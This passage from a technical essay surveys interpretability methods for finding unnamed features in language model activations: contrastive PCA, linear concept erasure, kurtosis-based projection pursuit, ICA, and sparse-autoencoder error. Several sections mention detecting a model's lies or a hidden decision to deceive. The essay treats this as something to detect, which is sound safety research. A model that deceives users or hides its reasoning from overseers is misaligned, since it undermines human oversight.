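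Language model activations also have many more dimensions than this data. With 128 dimensions and eight clusters, one update took about two minutes on a laptop. The time grows with the cube of the number of dimensions, so an update on activations with 5,120 dimensions would take about 64,000 times as long.

### Subtracting a comparison set

Instead of stating expectations, an analyst can supply data that contain only what is expected. Contrastive PCA, which Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, introduced, looks for directions with high variance in the data of interest and low variance in a comparison set. If *C*_A and *C*_B are the two covariance matrices, it finds the *v* of length one that maximises

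*v*ᵀ(*C*_A − α*C*_B)*v*,

where α sets how strongly variance in the comparison set counts against a direction.

In one test, Abid and colleagues placed handwritten zeros and ones on photographs of grass. Ordinary PCA mostly picked up the grass and did not separate the digits. Contrastive PCA separated the digits when the comparison set was plain photographs of grass, and photographs of bicycles or the sky worked about as well. In another test, they applied the method to protein measurements from mice that had received shock therapy, using measurements from mice that had not as the comparison set. It separated most of the mice with Down syndrome from the others, although the researchers had given it no information about the condition.

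This method can find x₄. Suppose the comparison set has the same distribution as the toy data except that x₄ is always zero. With α = 1, the variance differences for the four coordinates are 0, 0, 0 and 0.25, so x₄ ranks first despite having the least variance. But in practice the variances have to be estimated. With 1,000 inputs in each set, the difference between the two estimates of the topic's variance would have a standard deviation of about 0.6, enough to hide x₄. Raising α to 2 fixes this by making the differences for the other three coordinates clearly negative.

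With real data, the analyst doesn't know which α is right. Fermino de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA*, compared happy and angry faces with neutral faces of the same people. With α = 1.7, the method separated the two expressions. With α = 0.2, it separated the faces by skin colour, which varied equally in both sets, and this wrong answer gave the cleaner clusters. They propose dividing the difference in variance by the total variance,

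*v*ᵀ(*C*_A − *C*_B)*v* / *v*ᵀ(*C*_A + *C*_B)*v*,

which needs no α. In the toy case, this ratio is 1 for x₄ and close to zero for the other coordinates.

For a language model, the comparison set could be an earlier version's activations on the same text. Comparing variances would reveal a change that made x₄ equal to +5 and −5 equally often. The averages that Minder and colleagues compared would miss it, because the two values cancel out. Neither comparison works if the feature is equally active in both sets. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*, also warn that the method gives no measure of statistical significance, so any pattern it finds needs a separate test.

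### Erasing a labelled concept

Concept erasure uses labels instead of a comparison set. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. The paper derives the smallest change to the activations that achieves this:

*a*′ = *a* − *W*⁺*PW*(*a* − *μ*).

Here *μ* is the average activation and *W* rescales the data so that every direction has variance one. *P* keeps only the directions related to the label, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this removes at most one direction for a yes/no label.

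People mostly use erasure to reduce bias or to test whether a model relies on a concept. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, used it to uncover other patterns. When they grouped summaries of US bills and senators' tweets by their embeddings, many groups contained mainly one kind of text. After they erased information about the source from the embeddings, the groups were more balanced and still had coherent subjects. In a test that mixed bills with newspaper articles, erasure made the groups match human topic categories better for all ten embedding models. Erasing the language of documents also made it easier to find texts about the same event, and in one multilingual search the share of correct first results rose from 18% to 83%. These results show that erasing a dominant concept can expose weaker patterns. But the researchers already knew the topics and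 events, so the results don't show that an analyst will recognise an unfamiliar pattern.

Erasure could help to expose lies that PCA ranks low because a model's directions for truth and assertion nearly always agree. Suppose each direction is +1 or −1, both values are equally common, and the two disagree on one input in 100. Erasing truth leaves

assertion − 0.98 × truth,

which has a size of 0.02 when the model is honest and 1.98 when it lies. What had been a slight disagreement between two large signals is now a rare, large value.

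But erasure can remove part of an unexpected feature. In the email example, whether an email came from a journalist had a correlation of 0.40 with whether it was a complaint. If the network stores each fact along its own direction, erasing complaints removes 0.40², or 16%, of the variance of the journalist feature. With a correlation of 0.95, it would remove 90%, and if the network used one direction for both facts, it would remove everything. Fan and colleagues warn that their method may distort content related to the erased label, and *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites several studies in which linear erasure removed useful information along with the concept.

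Erasure can also remove too little. If the analyst in the toy case erases the topic and the declared concept *y*, x₁ and x₂ disappear, but x₃ stays because its average is the same for *y* = 1 and *y* = 0. A nonlinear classifier could still use x₃ to predict *y* correctly about 77% of the time. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) describes this as a general limitation of linear erasure. The analyst might find x₃ in the remainder and mistake part of a known concept for a new one.

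### Searching for directions that are not normal

After erasure, the toy case still contains x₃ and x₄, and a search by variance ranks x₃ above x₄. Projection pursuit is a family of methods that rank directions by some other measure of interest, usually how far their values depart from a normal distribution. It dates from the 1970s, when users of an early program for exploring data preferred views that showed structure over views with high variance. Statisticians later argued that the normal distribution is the least interesting.

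A common measure is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for any normal distribution. For x₄, the fourth power is 625 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest, so the kurtosis is 6.25/0.25² = 100.

| Measure | x₃ | x₄ as defined | x₄ if normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Kurtosis | 3 | 100 | 3 |
| Variance minus that in a comparison set without x₄ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

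A search by kurtosis therefore finds x₄ without any label for it. But if x₄ were normally distributed with the same variance, the search would fail, because x₃ and x₄ would form a round cloud with no preferred axes after rescaling to equal variance. The analyst would then need other information, such as a comparison set or the effect of each direction on the model's output.

A feature with high kurtosis may also be unimportant. A feature like x₄, which is zero except on a share *p* of inputs where it is plus or minus a fixed amount, has a kurtosis of 1/*p*. This depends only on how rare the feature is, so a typing error would score as high as an equally rare lie. De Bie and colleagues ran a standard search for non-normal directions on newsgroup posts and got directions that put almost all their weight on a single word.

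In *A New Algorithm for Exploratory Projection Pursuit*, Dayal (2018) argues that the normal distribution is nothing special, and that analysts should choose their own standard of what is uninteresting. The example is Randu, a faulty random number generator. Its numbers, plotted in groups of three, spread across a cube but lie on 15 parallel planes. The cube and the planes are both far from normal, and standard measures may pick up either. An analyst who knows that the data came from a random number generator already expects the cube, and so would learn something new only from the planes.

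When the analyst lacks such knowledge, Dayal suggests shuffling each measurement separately across the data. This keeps each measurement's distribution but destroys the relations between measurements, so any difference between the shuffled and original data reflects those relations. In the toy case, this would hide x₄, because the coordinates are already independent and shuffling leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

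### Independent components in language models

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for a whole set of non-normal directions at once. It first rescales the data so that every direction has variance one, then rotates the axes until the values along them are as far from normal as possible. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to three small language models, using a million activations from each layer. They first scaled every activation to the same length because a few very long ones made the calculation unstable.

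They then examined 150 randomly chosen components. Annotators read the texts on which each component was strongest, proposed a description and tested it on new sentences. They could describe 142 components, 127 of them with high confidence. Some components responded to single words, such as "after", and others to broader patterns, such as the language of video games or a reference back to one of two alternatives. A second expert tested the 127 high-confidence descriptions on more sentences and found support for 121 and partial support for the other six.

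ICA also found directions that a public SAE for the same layer had missed. Many ICA components only weakly matched any of the SAE's directions, and in the weakest matches that Liu and Han examined, the nearest SAE direction was inactive on the text where the component was strongest. The two methods have different implicit priors, so looking for where they disagree is an easy way to find candidates for closer study.

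However, components with lower kurtosis tended to depend on more of the preceding text (correlations of −0.41 to −0.50 between kurtosis and the amount of text needed). A decision to deceive someone probably depends on a long stretch of conversation, so a search that starts with the highest kurtosis might reach it late. ICA also returns no more components than an activation has numbers, and for some layers Liu and Han had to use fewer.

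In a space with many dimensions, chance alone can produce high kurtosis. Suppose *n* activations, each with *d* numbers, are normal noise rescaled to variance one. Projecting them onto the direction of any one activation gives a value of about √*d* for that activation and ordinary values for the rest, which adds about *d*²/*n* to the kurtosis along that direction. With 5,120 numbers per activation, the kurtosis is about 29 for a million activations and about 265 for 100,000, far above the 100 for x₄. Analysts should therefore run the same search on artificial noise of the same size before they interpret a high value.

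### What sparse autoencoders fail to rebuild

An analyst can also study the part of an activation that an SAE fails to rebuild. Unlike the free latents of a partly supervised dictionary, this remainder isn't divided into entries that somebody could read. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, calculated it for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models as

*e* = *a* − *â*,

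where *â* is the reconstruction. They then tried to predict *e* by multiplying the activation *a* by a fixed matrix *B*. On activations that they had not used to fit *B*, this explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the errors, depending on the SAE. Random errors would not be so predictable, and Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions. Larger SAEs also tended to have trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones.

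They called *Ba* the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error. In the middle layers they studied, larger SAEs with the same number of active entries had less linear error but about as much nonlinear error. They also trained new SAEs on each part separately. The SAE for linear error left about 54% of the variance unexplained and the one for nonlinear error about 59%, and the entries for linear error scored as somewhat easier to interpret in an automated test. Linear error therefore seems more likely to contain features that a larger dictionary would find. Nonlinear error may not consist of separate features at all, but both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

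*Resurrecting the Salmon* reports that SAEs trained only on clinical text had a smaller reconstruction error than general ones. It also reports that a larger share of that error was nonlinear, as one would expect if the clinical SAEs had learned more of the linear features.

A large SAE error is therefore weak evidence that a model has a hidden feature, and an analyst can't interpret the error by inspection. Since 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's size can be predicted from the activation, one untested option is to rank inputs by how far their error exceeds the prediction and read the highest-ranked first. A rare feature that the SAE lacks might stand out more in this ranking than in a ranking by error size alone.

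### Reporting what the named concepts leave out

Researchers could make declared priors easier to judge by reporting how much they leave out. The following measures are proposals, not established standards. For variance, let *â* be the activation rebuilt from the named concepts alone and *ā* the average activation. The share left out is

*U*_variance = Σ‖*a* − *â*‖² / Σ‖*a* − *ā*‖².

For behaviour, replace the activations with *â* while the model runs and measure its prediction loss, *L*_named. Compare this with the loss of the intact model, *L*_full, and the loss when every activation is replaced by the average, *L*_average:

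*U*_behaviour = (*L*_named − *L*_full) / (*L*_average − *L*_full).

Both measures are 0 if the named concepts account for everything and 1 if they do no better than the average activation. They can differ widely because a small share of the variance may have a large effect on the output.

In the toy case, naming x₁ and x₂ leaves out 11.1% of the variance. Naming x₃ as well reduces this to 2.2%, which looks reassuring even though all of x₄ is still missing. The average loss can also hide a rare feature, so researchers should report the increase in loss on the worst-affected inputs too, say the top 0.1%, and include some of those inputs for others to read.

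A third measure would compare the highest kurtosis in the remainder with the highest that the same search finds in normally distributed noise with the same number of inputs and dimensions. A large gap would show that the remainder still has structure, but it could also have structure without one, as the normal version of x₄ shows. It would also help to report how much of the remainder anyone has examined.

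None of these measures reliably detects merging. If the complaint score also rises for journalists, all the variance and behaviour it explains is still credited to the complaint concept, so the report looks more complete than it is. Rounding the named scores to on or off and measuring behaviour again, as in the test for leakage in concept bottlenecks, could reveal some of these cases.
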